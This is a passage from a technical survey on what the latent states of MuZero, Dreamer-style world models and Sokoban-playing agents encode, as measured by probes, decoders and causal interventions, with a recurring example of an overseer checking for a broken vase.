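De Vries and colleagues also traced one successful drive through the latent space in two ways. They first encoded every real observation along the route, then encoded only the starting observation and unrolled the dynamics model with the same actions. The unrolled path went through a completely different region of the latent space, although one would expect the two paths to overlap. Repeated experiments gave the same result.

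MuZero's loss allows predicted latent states to differ from encoded ones because no term in it compares the two. Training on several predicted steps requires the dynamics model to take its own outputs as inputs, but a nonlinear network can handle those in a region of latent space separate from the encoded states.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect side effects in MuZero's predictions. Suppose an overseer trains a probe for the vase on encoded latent states and then applies it to predicted ones. The predicted states may be unlike anything in the probe's training data, so the probe could fail even if the dynamics model correctly predicted the broken vase. The overseer would have to train the probe on predicted states, labelled with whether the vase actually broke when the agent took the same actions.

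The predicted states did contain enough information to drive the car. In one test, the agents received real observations only at intervals and relied on their models in between. All of them still solved MountainCar when they received an observation every tenth step.

To bring the two regions together, de Vries and colleagues tried adding one of two penalties to the loss. With $s_t^k$ for the latent state predicted $k$ steps after time $t$, $h$ for the encoder and $d$ for a new decoder, they are

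$$\ell_{\text{contrastive}} = \sum_{k} \lVert h(o_{t+k}) - s_t^k \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{decoding}} = \sum_{k} \lVert o_{t+k} - d(s_t^k) \rVert^2.$$

The contrastive penalty pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of what the agent observed at that step. It holds these later encodings fixed, so only the predictions move. The decoding penalty requires the predicted latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

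Both penalties kept the paths closer together, especially the contrastive one. They also made MuZero learn MountainCar faster, though it reached the same final performance without them. Neither helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets frequent rewards. In a single training run, an agent with the contrastive penalty and a four-number latent state learned to drive for up to 200 steps, a full episode, without a new observation.

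The two penalties should have different effects on how the latent state represents the vase. If the encoder already records whether the vase is intact, the contrastive penalty trains the dynamics model to update that record when the robot walks through the vase, a training signal that ordinary MuZero lacks. But if the encoder ignores the vase, the contrastive penalty can be low even when the predictions ignore it too. The decoding penalty favours encoders that record the vase, as Dreamer's reconstruction loss does.

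### Decoding five games

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) applied the decoding idea to larger problems in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero together with a decoder on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board) and three Atari games. They compared the decoded images with the real ones, both directly after encoding an observation and after unrolling the model for 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps.

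For each game they also trained a MuZero without the decoder. The scores below are Elo ratings for the board games and average returns for the Atari games. The 89-point Elo advantage in Go corresponds to winning about 62% of games.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Main errors in the decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stones blur after 20 steps |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Some blurry, misplaced stones; worse after 20 steps |
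| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing from the start; paddle, bricks and score blur later |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 | Ghosts blurry from the start; Ms. Pac-Man and score blur later |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball and score blur |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder makes little overall difference to play. The differences in the table may be mostly due to chance, since the Go rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend across different weights for the extra losses.

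In Go and Gomoku, images decoded after unrolling from the first move still followed the course of the real game in a PCA plot, but in Atari they did so only when the model had unrolled five steps. This is probably more because the boards are simple than because of how the models were trained. Each action specifies where a stone goes, so the dynamics model can copy the old board and add one stone, whereas in Ms. Pac-Man it also has to predict where the ghosts will go. Guei and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because training unrolls only five steps, but the board-game models were also trained on five steps.

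MuZero can play well with blurry predictions partly because its search averages the values of many predicted states. In Go, this average had a much smaller error than the individual values. But averaging didn't stop play from getting worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man when the search used thousands of simulations per move.

### The blurred score

The on-screen score is the closest thing to a reward-irrelevant feature in this study. It records past reward, and in Breakout it adds almost nothing to what the remaining bricks show about future reward. It matters more in the other two games, because Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points and Ms. Pac-Man awards an extra life at 10,000.

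The score blurred after unrolling in all three games, but this doesn't show that MuZero stops keeping track of things it doesn't need, because the ball blurred as well. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even before unrolling, yet an agent that averages 359 points must have some information about where the ball is, or at least about which way to move the paddle. So the decoder can miss a feature that the latent state contains. The errors fit the size and movement of the objects better than their relevance. Small details contribute little to the reconstruction loss, and the score is hard to predict because the model has to get every reward right and add it to the previous total.

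Guei and colleagues' pictures of a Gomoku search tree raise the same difficulty. In one branch, the search continued after Black had won, and White then also completed five in a row. The decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted values still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. Guei and colleagues attribute the blurring to the model's unfamiliarity with such positions. The model might instead keep the value and discard the board because no further stone can affect the result, but this is less likely, since the boards also blurred after illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

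Gomoku would allow a fairer comparison. If every possible line of five through a point already contains both a black and a white stone, the colour of a stone on that point can't affect the result, as with a dead cell in Hex. One could check whether the decoder gets such stones wrong sooner than other stones on the same board.

### Why the decoder changes what it measures

These images come from a modified MuZero. Guei and colleagues trained all its networks on the combined loss

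$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}},$$

where the consistency term, like the contrastive penalty above, aligns predicted latent states with encoded ones. For the encoder's parameters $\theta_h$, the gradient that drives training is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{MuZero}}}{\partial \theta_h} + \lambda_d \frac{\partial L_{\text{decoder}}}{\partial \theta_h} + \lambda_c \frac{\partial L_{\text{consistency}}}{\partial \theta_h}.$$

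The second term, unlike the first, trains the encoder to keep an irrelevant feature such as the vase. Its weight $\lambda_d$ was 25 in the Atari games. If the decoded image shows the vase, the latent state may contain it only because of the decoder's loss. Similar playing strength doesn't rule this out, since value-equivalent models can differ on every irrelevant feature.

In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong when the decoder loss weight $\lambda_d$ was 15 or less and much better at 25 or above, and adding the consistency loss made them much clearer. A lower weight also gives the decoder smaller updates, so it may have learned less in the same number of training steps. These results therefore don't establish that ordinary MuZero, with $\lambda_d = 0$, keeps even less of the picture.

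### A decoder that leaves MuZero unchanged

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. For two of the games, Chaser and Climber, they trained a decoder but blocked its errors from reaching the rest of the network, so that it couldn't influence MuZero. They compared its images with those from a MuZero trained with a reconstruction loss.

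In Chaser, ordinary MuZero's latent state contained the character's precise position at the current moment, but no longer did after five unrolled steps. The version with the reconstruction loss could still predict it. Anand and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since a value-equivalent model should keep whatever the task requires. They suggest that even the relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from reward alone in complicated games.

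This is the most direct look at what an unmodified MuZero keeps, but there are reasons for caution. The evidence consists of example images with circles around well and badly reconstructed objects, without a score for any feature. The two decoders also seem to have learned from different losses. The one for ordinary MuZero minimised the average squared error, while the reconstruction loss added the error of the single worst pixel value:

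$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}(x_i - y_i)^2 + \max_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2.$$

The second term matters a lot for small objects. In a 96×96 colour image, a 3×3-pixel vase that is wrong by 0.5 in every colour value adds only 0.00024 to the average but can add 0.25 to the maximum, about a thousand times as much. Some of the extra sharpness may therefore come from how the decoder was trained rather than from a difference between the latent states.

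MuZero also hadn't mastered these games. Its median score on new levels was 0.24 in Chaser and 0.42 in Climber, where 1 is the highest possible score. The reconstruction loss raised the Climber score to 0.76 but left the Chaser score at 0.24, so better pictures of the character did not lead to better play in Chaser. Because MuZero was weak at these games, its failure to keep track of its own character doesn't show what a strong agent would discard.

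Anand and colleagues discuss the positions of characters and enemies, all of which affect reward. Procgen also varies the background from level to level, and a purely decorative background does not affect reward. A probe on the same frozen latent states could have tested whether MuZero records which background is present, both in the current latent state and after five unrolled steps. No published study appears to have probed an unmodified MuZero for this or any other feature that never affects reward.

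Another experiment by Anand and colleagues gives weak evidence about what MuZero keeps. A feature that is useless for one task may be needed for the next, so an agent that discards it should be slower to adapt. After training on 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero learned new tasks somewhat faster than an agent trained from scratch, and adding a reconstruction loss gave no clear further benefit. Anand and colleagues suggest that the modest advantage may be due to MuZero's model over-representing the features that mattered in its training tasks. The experiment can't separate this explanation from others, such as the difficulty of discovering a new task's reward, and training on the new tasks also changes the encoder.

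### Predicting rewards without forgetting the background

In *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a reward-irrelevant feature in other agents. They trained simulated robots to move in front of unrelated videos.

They compared several extra training tasks for the encoder. In one, a network predicted the next few rewards from the current observation and a planned sequence of actions, much as MuZero does, but without unrolling a latent state step by step. In another, it learned to match an observation with one from a few steps later. The background helps identify which frames belong together, so it is useful for matching but not for predicting rewards.

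Wang and colleagues then froze the encoders and recorded the robots in front of 20 videos that the agents had never seen. A small neural network, the probe, predicted which video was playing from the encoder's output. If the output contained no information about the video, the probe's best possible average loss would be $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, so a lower loss means that the output keeps more information about the background.

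Predicting rewards did not require background information, but the encoder that predicted them retained almost exactly as much of it as the one that matched observations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result in an earlier version of the work, *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*.

Wang and colleagues' own method, CRESP, left less background information than the others. It predicts the whole distribution of the reward sequence $\mathbf{R}$ through its characteristic function,

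$$\varphi(\boldsymbol\omega) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{i\langle\boldsymbol\omega, \mathbf{R}\rangle}\big].$$

In practice, the network receives 256 random sets of weights $\boldsymbol\omega$, and for each it predicts the cosine and sine of the weighted sum of rewards. Neither these targets nor the rewards themselves depend on the background, yet the two methods retained different amounts of it, so the amount retained must also depend on the details of training. It is hard to guess how much MuZero would retain. In Atari, it too predicts distributions instead of single numbers, but separately for each reward and value.

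Two weaknesses in the measurement make the result less certain. Wang and colleagues describe splitting the data into training and test sets by individual transition, about 125 per episode, rather than by whole episode, which would have been safer. Test frames can therefore have neighbours in the training set, which would lower the loss for every encoder and could hide differences between them. They also didn't probe an untrained encoder, so it isn't clear whether training on reward reduced the information about the background, increased it or left it unchanged. In the 2019 Atari study, probes of PPO agents scored lower than probes of an untrained network, though mostly on features that can matter for reward.

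Even so, this is the best evidence on whether learning to predict rewards removes irrelevant information, and it suggests that much of it can remain. But a background video fills much of the image, and information about a small vase might not be kept as well.

### When reward fails to teach what matters

An agent trained on reward can also fail to learn about features that it needs. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies this with finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string of symbols. At each step, the agent picks the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees the symbols but not the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for instance, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns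 the reward if the final count is even.

The agent needs the hidden state to choose its last few symbols well, so the state is instrumentally relevant. Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best achievable success rate and check the agent's network for the true state at every step. The agents used a recurrent network trained with either PPO or A2C, an older algorithm that performed worse here. Allchin measures probe success by "recovery", the chance-corrected accuracy described earlier.

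On parity, A2C did no better than random play, and a probe barely beat guessing. PPO did better on both measures. On a task that requires counting in threes, one version of PPO reached 96% of the best achievable success rate, and its probe was right 34 percentage points more often than guessing. As the counters grew, PPO fell behind agents that also trained to predict the true state. With 11 states, its probe's advantage over guessing was only 31% of theirs.

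Allchin then generated 153 new automata. In 103 of them, no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to keep count from the beginning. Recovery was below 0.5 in 86 of these, compared with 20 of the other 50. The network was large enough in every case, because the same type of network learned the states almost perfectly when trained on them directly. With a nonlinear probe, recovery stayed below 0.5 in 103 of the 106 failures.

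Most agents that lacked the state also played badly. Their median success rate was 48% of the best achievable, and only two of the 106 cases reached 85%. In these tasks, agents that did well usually represented the relevant state. But a feature's absence doesn't prove it was irrelevant, since the agent may have failed to learn it. That could also explain the missing character in Chaser.

A causal intervention gave mixed results. Allchin edited the network's activations along the direction that the probe associated with a different state, and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suits that state. Seven agents with extra training to predict the state switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Five agents trained on reward alone, on a task where the probe could read the state well, switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with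 4% to 7% for random edits. Two of these five were no more sensitive to the probe-based edit than to a random one.

These agents are not MuZero, and they must work out the automaton's state from a history of symbols. But when a vase is in plain view, the encoder only has to pass on what it receives. The automaton's state is more like a vase that has gone out of sight, which the agent would have to remember without being rewarded for it.

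The collection also contains a few reward-irrelevant features. In ten of the automata, the agent can reach two interchangeable states, from which any later string of symbols leads to the same result. Allchin merged states that never require different decisions and scored the probes again. No automaton changed category, so irrelevant distinctions don't explain the low scores. It is still unknown whether the networks represent the interchangeable states differently, but a probe trained only on those states could test this.

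## What do Dreamer's latent states keep?

DreamerV3's latent states contain a good deal of information that never affects reward, and this has been measured more directly than in AlphaZero or MuZero. But the model often loses this information when it predicts future states. Vakalis (2026) notes in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* that a latent state can also contain a variable that the model updates incorrectly, so information that survives may not change when it should.

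### The NoisyShape experiment

Zhang and colleagues built a test environment called NoisyShape. Each 64×64 image shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon, in one of three sizes and one of four colours, in front of a video frame. Two of the agent's four actions move the colour forwards or backwards through a cycle. The other two make the shape grow or shrink, and a large shape that grows again becomes the next shape at its smallest size. At every step the environment puts the shape in a random place and picks a new background from 6,208 video frames.

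The rewards in NoisyShape are random noise. Zhang and colleagues call colour, shape and size relevant because the agent's actions control them. But under the definition used here, every feature is fully reward-irrelevant, because none of them changes the rewards. The experiment therefore measures what DreamerV3 keeps when reward gives it no guidance. An agent with a real task might divide its latent state differently.

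A random policy played 500 episodes of 200 steps to provide training data for the probes. Zhang and colleagues ran these episodes through the frozen model and saved its latent states, each with 1,536 numbers (512 for the memory $h_t$ and 1,024 for $z_t$). The probes were neural networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. To test imagination, Zhang and colleagues unrolled the model for 15 steps with random actions on separate episodes, and used the environment's rules to work out what the colour, shape and size should be after those steps.

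They also ran easier and harder versions of the environment. These are DreamerV3's results, averaged over three training runs, with accuracies in per cent and position as mean squared error in units of the image width:

| Environment | Shape, encoded | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, after 15 steps | Position error, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, plain background | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
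| Random position, plain background | 99.9 | 67.6 | 92.5 | 0.002 |
| Random position, random video frames (NoisyShape) | 69.4 | 29.0 | 87.5 | 0.006 |
| Random position, video playing in order | 78.0 | 27.0 | 81.3 | 0.005 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33.3 | 0.071 |

In NoisyShape, the position error of 0.006 means a typical miss of about 5 pixels, compared with 17 for always guessing the centre. The probe explains about 92% of the variation in position, even though the position at one step does not help predict anything at the next. The latent state's record of the shape was poor from the start and close to chance after 15 steps, although the model could have predicted the shape exactly from the actions.

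### Updating a feature or repeating it

The 15 imagined actions are random and about half of them affect the colour, so by the end every colour is almost equally likely. A model that repeated the starting colour would be right 25% of the time. DreamerV3's probe was right 99.7% of the time, so the model had updated the colour correctly through a string of changes. For size, repeating the starting value would score 33%, and DreamerV3 scored 87.5%, though its score varied a lot between training runs. These results are good evidence that Dreamer can predict how its actions will change something that never affects reward.

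Shape changes more slowly, since it takes up to three steps of growth to reach the next one. Let $P(d)$ be the probability that the 15 actions leave the shape and size $d$ places further along their cycle of twelve. Averaging over the three possible starting sizes, the chance that the shape is the same at the end is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[3P(0) + 4P(1) + 2P(2)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{3}\big[0.43 + 0.54 + 0.22\big] \approx 0.40.$$

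A model that encoded the starting shape perfectly and never updated it would score 40%. DreamerV3's probe identified the starting shape only 69% of the time, which lowers the expected score to roughly 34%. The actual score was 29%, so the information about shape faded rather than just going out of date. On a plain background the score was 68%, well above 40%, so there the model tracked many of the changes.

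Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained the probes on encoded states and then applied them to imagined ones. De Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's predicted states can lie apart from its encoded states, where such a probe might fail. Dreamer's KL terms pull its predicted and encoded states together, and the probes for colour worked almost perfectly on both, so a mismatch between the two kinds of state probably isn't the main reason for the collapse. But a probe trained on imagined states might recover more of the shape.

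### Why the shape goes and the position stays

Zhang and colleagues blame the reconstruction loss, which gives more weight to large regions of the image than to small ones. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues make the same argument in *R2-Dreamer* (2026).

The sizes of the shapes support this. A small circle in NoisyShape covers 129 pixels and a small square covers 82. Drawing the circle in place of the square gets only 47 pixels wrong, about 1% of the image. Confusing a small circle with a medium one gets 288 pixels wrong. Drawing the small circle in the wrong colour affects all 129 of its pixels, and drawing it in the wrong place affects up to 258. Shape errors usually affect the fewest pixels, and shape is the feature DreamerV3 lost. Position errors can affect many more, so training encourages the encoder to record position even if it is useless for prediction.

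A version with two shapes in each image supports this explanation. DreamerV3 encoded both shapes' positions precisely, but a probe for the smaller shape's form was only 40% accurate even before imagination, and its accuracy fell to chance level during imagination.

Contrast matters as well as area. In another version, the shapes had textures cut from the background videos. When Zhang and colleagues also blended the shapes half into the background, DreamerV3's position error rose from 0.010 to 0.041, and the accuracy of identifying the texture fell from almost 100% to 52%. The shapes were still the same size, but getting them wrong now added less to the squared error. Dreamer might therefore represent a transparent vase less accurately than a bright one of the same size.

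However, pixel area can't be the whole explanation. Even on a plain white background, with no large distraction to reconstruct, random position alone lowered the accuracy for shape from 100% to 68% after 15 steps. One possible reason is that the model has to generate a new position at every imagined step. These positions feed into the same memory that carries the shape and may gradually corrupt it.

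Before these probes, researchers had suspected that Dreamer neglects small objects. In *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022), Seo, Hafner and colleagues argued that using a single model to learn both images and dynamics, as DreamerV2 did, makes it hard to model how a robot interacts with small objects. Their alternative learned images separately, by filling in hidden parts. It succeeded 81.7% of the time across 50 simulated manipulation tasks, while DreamerV2 succeeded 67.9% of the time. The success rates fit the explanation, but they don't measure what either latent state contained.

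### Backgrounds and predictable motion

The shape's position in NoisyShape is unpredictable, so Zhang and colleagues made a variant in which the shape moves in a straight line and bounces off the edges, whatever the agent does. DreamerV3 learned to predict this motion even though the shape did not affect reward. Its position error was 0.0003 at encoding (a typical miss of about 1 pixel) and 0.0034 after 15 imagined steps (about 4 pixels), compared with 0.135 (about 24 pixels) for guessing the centre.

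This variant also provides the most direct evidence that DreamerV3 stores scenery. The background at each step was a random frame from a pool of 20. A probe trained on the latent state identified the current frame with 82% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

The KL terms are too weak to stop the latent state from encoding the background. Identifying one frame out of 20 takes about 3 nats, which adds at most 0.3 to the encoder's loss, while reconstructing a background that fills most of the image reduces the loss by far more.

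### When predictions of relevant features drift

Features that matter to the task can also be encoded well but predicted badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured this in DreamerV3 on the balancing and reaching tasks described earlier. They unrolled the model with recorded actions and compared each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the real observation at the same time step. This measure, latent rollout consistency, is an $R^2$, so 100% means the two always agree.

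For the pole on a cart, a DreamerV3 that received the exact physical state scored 95% after 10 steps and 82% after 30, while one that learned from images scored 64% after 10 steps. Across the agents and tasks, probes usually recovered positions from the encoded states with small errors. They recovered velocities less accurately, and an error in velocity becomes an error in position a few steps later. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the motion imagined by the image-based models and found that it diverged from the real motion within 30 steps (0.6 seconds).

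The DreamerV3 agents could still solve tasks with such poor predictions because Dreamer doesn't look ahead when it acts. But a person who wants to see what an action will do before the robot takes it has to rely on those predictions.

The pole and the NoisyShape colours are very different tests because small errors accumulate in a continuous quantity like the pole's angle, but needn't in a colour, which has one of four values and changes in whole steps. Whether a vase is broken is more like a colour, but whether the robot will hit it depends on continuous motion.

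### What reward adds to reconstruction

An informative reward can change what Dreamer encodes, mostly where reconstruction leaves something out. Vakalis trained a DreamerV3-style model on images that mixed four slowly varying quantities with a more conspicuous distractor. A linear probe on the images recovered the four quantities with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so the images contained the information, and any quantity missing from the latent state was one the model had not encoded.

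Vakalis then trained the model to predict a reward and value that depended on one combination of the four quantities. The probe's $R^2$ for all four together was only 0.10, compared with 0.77 when the model had to predict all four. Training on targets that covered one, two, three or four independent combinations added that many independent directions to the latent state, on average over three runs. Giving more weight to a single target did not add any others. When the reward depended on the distractor instead, the distractor could be decoded with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

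These figures apply only to $z_t$, because Vakalis made the model compute its predictions from that part of the latent state. When the predictions could also use the memory $h_t$, the model met the target through $h_t$ and left the distractor in $z_t$. Ordinary Dreamer predicts reward from both parts. Probes of it should also use both, since a feature missing from one may be in the other.

In a different environment, where four quantities were visible in every image, reconstruction put all four into the latent state and reward added nothing. A vase in plain view is closer to this case. Vakalis also tested a cue that appeared early in an episode and then disappeared. The cue stayed in memory whether or not the training objective required it, but it faded over time. Dreamer might therefore remember a vase for a while after turning away from it.

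Some features are never visible in a single image. In one of Vakalis's environments, a hidden number governed how part of the observation changed from step to step. It could be estimated from the observations with an $R^2$ of 0.81, but it could not be decoded from any of five Dreamer-type models trained only to predict what came next. Tracking it would have lowered their prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the number, it became decodable with an $R^2$ of 0.78, although a second run needed ten times the weight on that output before this happened.

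### Recovering facts about cubes

An object's weight is another feature that a single image does not show. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well several models' latent states predict such features in a simulation of a robot arm stacking cubes. Their model, MIST-WM, starts from DreamerV3's latent state and learns a mask that keeps the parts useful for predicting reward. Before the main training, the agent practises skills chosen to reveal hidden differences between objects, such as lifting cubes of different weights.

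The table gives $R^2$ for MIST-WM, for the same model trained on data from random behaviour, and for DINO-WM, a world model that uses a pretrained image network:

| Factor | MIST-WM | MIST-WM, random data | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Gripper position | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Gripper orientation | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
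| Gripper opening | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Cube size | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Most of these factors matter for stacking, so the table gives little evidence about features that don't affect reward. It is more useful for showing how much the model's information depends on the agent's experience. The same model went from almost no information about mass to nearly all of it when the agent had handled the cubes in informative ways. An agent that has never touched a vase may be unable to learn how heavy or fragile it is, whatever its loss function.

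Feng and colleagues say the score for size is low because the agent can't change it. The training scenes also varied only mass, friction and orientation, one at a time, so the model may never have needed to distinguish sizes. DINO-WM's score shows that size was visible in the test images. Every model also did badly on the gripper's opening, even though a robot has to open and close its gripper to stack cubes.

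These numbers are harder to apply to Dreamer itself because Feng and colleagues did not include an unmodified DreamerV3 in this comparison and gave each probe only the latent dimensions assigned to its factor. Information about size could therefore be elsewhere in the latent state. The paper also describes the probes as linear in one place and as small neural networks in another, which affects what the results show about how accessible the information is.

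### Dreamers without reconstruction

If the reconstruction loss makes Dreamer's latent state keep features that do not affect reward, removing it should leave fewer of them. *MuDreamer* replaces reconstruction with MuZero-like targets. Its model learns to predict value, reward, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent has just taken. Predicting the action helps when rewards are rare, and it encourages the model to encode what the agent's actions change. In the parcel room, however, the robot's own movement already reveals the action, so also encoding the broken vase would do little to improve that prediction.

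*MuDreamer* examines what its latent states contain using a decoder that does not affect the rest of the model. After five real frames, the decoder produced accurate pictures of 59 imagined frames, much as Dreamer's does. This is good evidence that the latent states keep features that determine reward, such as a robot's posture, but weak evidence that they keep an unchanging floor or sky, which the decoder could have memorized.

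Videos playing behind the robot are a better test. With these backgrounds, *MuDreamer* reports that its model learned to separate the relevant details from the background, while DreamerV3 concentrated on the background. This fits the explanation based on pixel area, but decoded images don't measure how much of the video remained. Using probes, Wang and colleagues found plenty of background information in an encoder trained to predict rewards, so a blurry background in a decoded image doesn't necessarily mean the information is gone.

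R2-Dreamer drops the decoder in a different way. It trains a linear map from the latent state to match the output of the image encoder, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between number $i$ of the mapped latent state and number $j$ of the encoder's output. The first sum makes each number agree with its counterpart, and the second discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. An object's weight in the loss no longer depends directly on its area, but it still doesn't depend on whether the object's features are predictable or useful.

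R2-Dreamer kept some useless information when Zhang and colleagues probed it in NoisyShape. Its position error at encoding was 0.028, so the latent state accounted for about 60% of the variation in a position that predicts nothing. Probes identified shape correctly only 38% of the time and size 75% of the time, both well below the results for DreamerV3. After 15 imagined steps, probe accuracy was at chance for shape and size, and had fallen from 99% to 71% for colour.

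The test puts R2-Dreamer at a disadvantage, since it would normally also learn from an informative reward. Still, the test shows that removing the decoder can lose controllable features without removing all of the noise. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes another variant, NE-Dreamer, which predicts the encoder's next output instead of matching the current one. NE-Dreamer should be less likely to encode a position that is about to change at random, and the same probes could test this.

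### What a filter leaves out

STARWM, Zhang and colleagues' own model, keeps the decoder but is designed to limit what passes through the latent state. An attention mechanism selects parts of the image, and only those parts enter the model that predicts the future. A separate network reconstructs the rest and is not used in imagination. The attention mechanism is trained to identify the action the agent took between two frames and to tell which frames follow one another.

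In NoisyShape, shape was decodable with 99.9% accuracy at encoding and 99.6% after 15 imagined steps, while the error for random position was close to that of guessing. In the variant with 20 backgrounds, the probe identified the background 5% of the time, which is chance level. None of these features affected reward, so STARWM filters features by whether they are controllable or predictable. It can therefore keep a feature that is irrelevant to reward and correctly predict how it changes.

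The latent state is less likely to keep objects that the agent doesn't control. Zhang and colleagues added a second shape whose colour and position stayed the same throughout each episode. With random backgrounds, a probe recovered its position with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, even after 15 imagined steps. With a video playing in order, the $R^2$ was at most 0.13 at encoding and below zero after imagination, although the colour could still be decoded. The second shape helps the attention tell which frames belong together only when there is no other cue, and a continuous video is just as good a cue.

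A test on recordings of a person operating a robot arm supports the same conclusion. The moving block filled 0.7% of the image and received 4.2% of the attention, six times its share of the image. Stationary blocks received 1.5 times their share, less than the 2.0 times they received when Zhang and colleagues paired the attention with the wrong images. The latent state could still have encoded the stationary blocks, because the test measured attention and didn't probe the state itself. But a vase is stationary until the robot hits it, so a filter that picks out objects only once they move could leave the vase out of every prediction made before the collision.

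## Does the agent use what a probe can read?

A good probe score doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Behavioural tests, such as those on the Hex agent, show whether an agent acts on a concept, but not whether it does so through the activations that the probe reads. Researchers test this with causal interventions, in which they edit the latent state so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The main experiments concern instrumentally relevant features, such as planned moves, in systems related to AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer.

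### How to edit a latent state

A linear probe with weights $w$ reads a feature from the weighted sum $w^{\top}z$. For an edit of a given size, moving the latent state along $w$ changes that sum the most:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use a version that moves the state no further than necessary to bring the sum up to a target $\alpha$:

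$$z' = z + \max(0,\ \alpha - w^{\top}z)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

For example, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $z = (1, 0)$, the sum is 3. To raise it to 10, the edit adds $7/25$ of $w$, which gives $z' = (1.84, 1.12)$. The agent then continues from the edited state.

An edit can change the agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use the feature. A large edit in any direction can push the latent state outside the range that occurred in training, and the agent may then act erratically. The experimenter therefore repeats the test with random directions of the same length. In a latent state of 1,536 numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to $w$, so it moves the state just as far but hardly changes the probe's output. If the experimenter tries several edit strengths and keeps the best, they need to do the same for the random edits.

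### Steering an agent in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent earns reward for pushing four boxes onto four targets, so the routes of the agent and the boxes are instrumentally relevant. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups of researchers edited the latent states of DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban without a separate model of the game or a built-in search.

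Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square. A probe that used only those numbers did much better than one that used the raw observation.

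For the interventions, they built 200 levels for each concept, with a short route and a long one that both solved the level. Left alone, the agent took the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the right move at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes or five random directions:

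| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe edits clearly worked, but judging how well requires comparing them with random edits. In the first layer, random edits sent the box the long way almost a third of the time, so most of the probe edits' 56% success rate there might have come from simply disrupting the short route. The results of random edits to the agent's route also varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points.

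Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar network on ordinary hard levels instead of handmade ones. They also probed for which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. The table compares how well each probe predicted with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The last column counts a success if any of the alternatives tried, such as the three other directions, worked:

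| Concept | Probe's F1 | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box had an F1 of 74, but editing along its direction changed the agent's action as intended only about one time in eighteen. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit will do. The table doesn't include random edits for comparison. Requiring a particular new action partly guards against counting erratic behaviour as success, but the best-case figures are more prone to this error because a disturbed agent has several chances to hit on one of the alternatives.

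### Why a weak effect doesn't prove that a feature is unused

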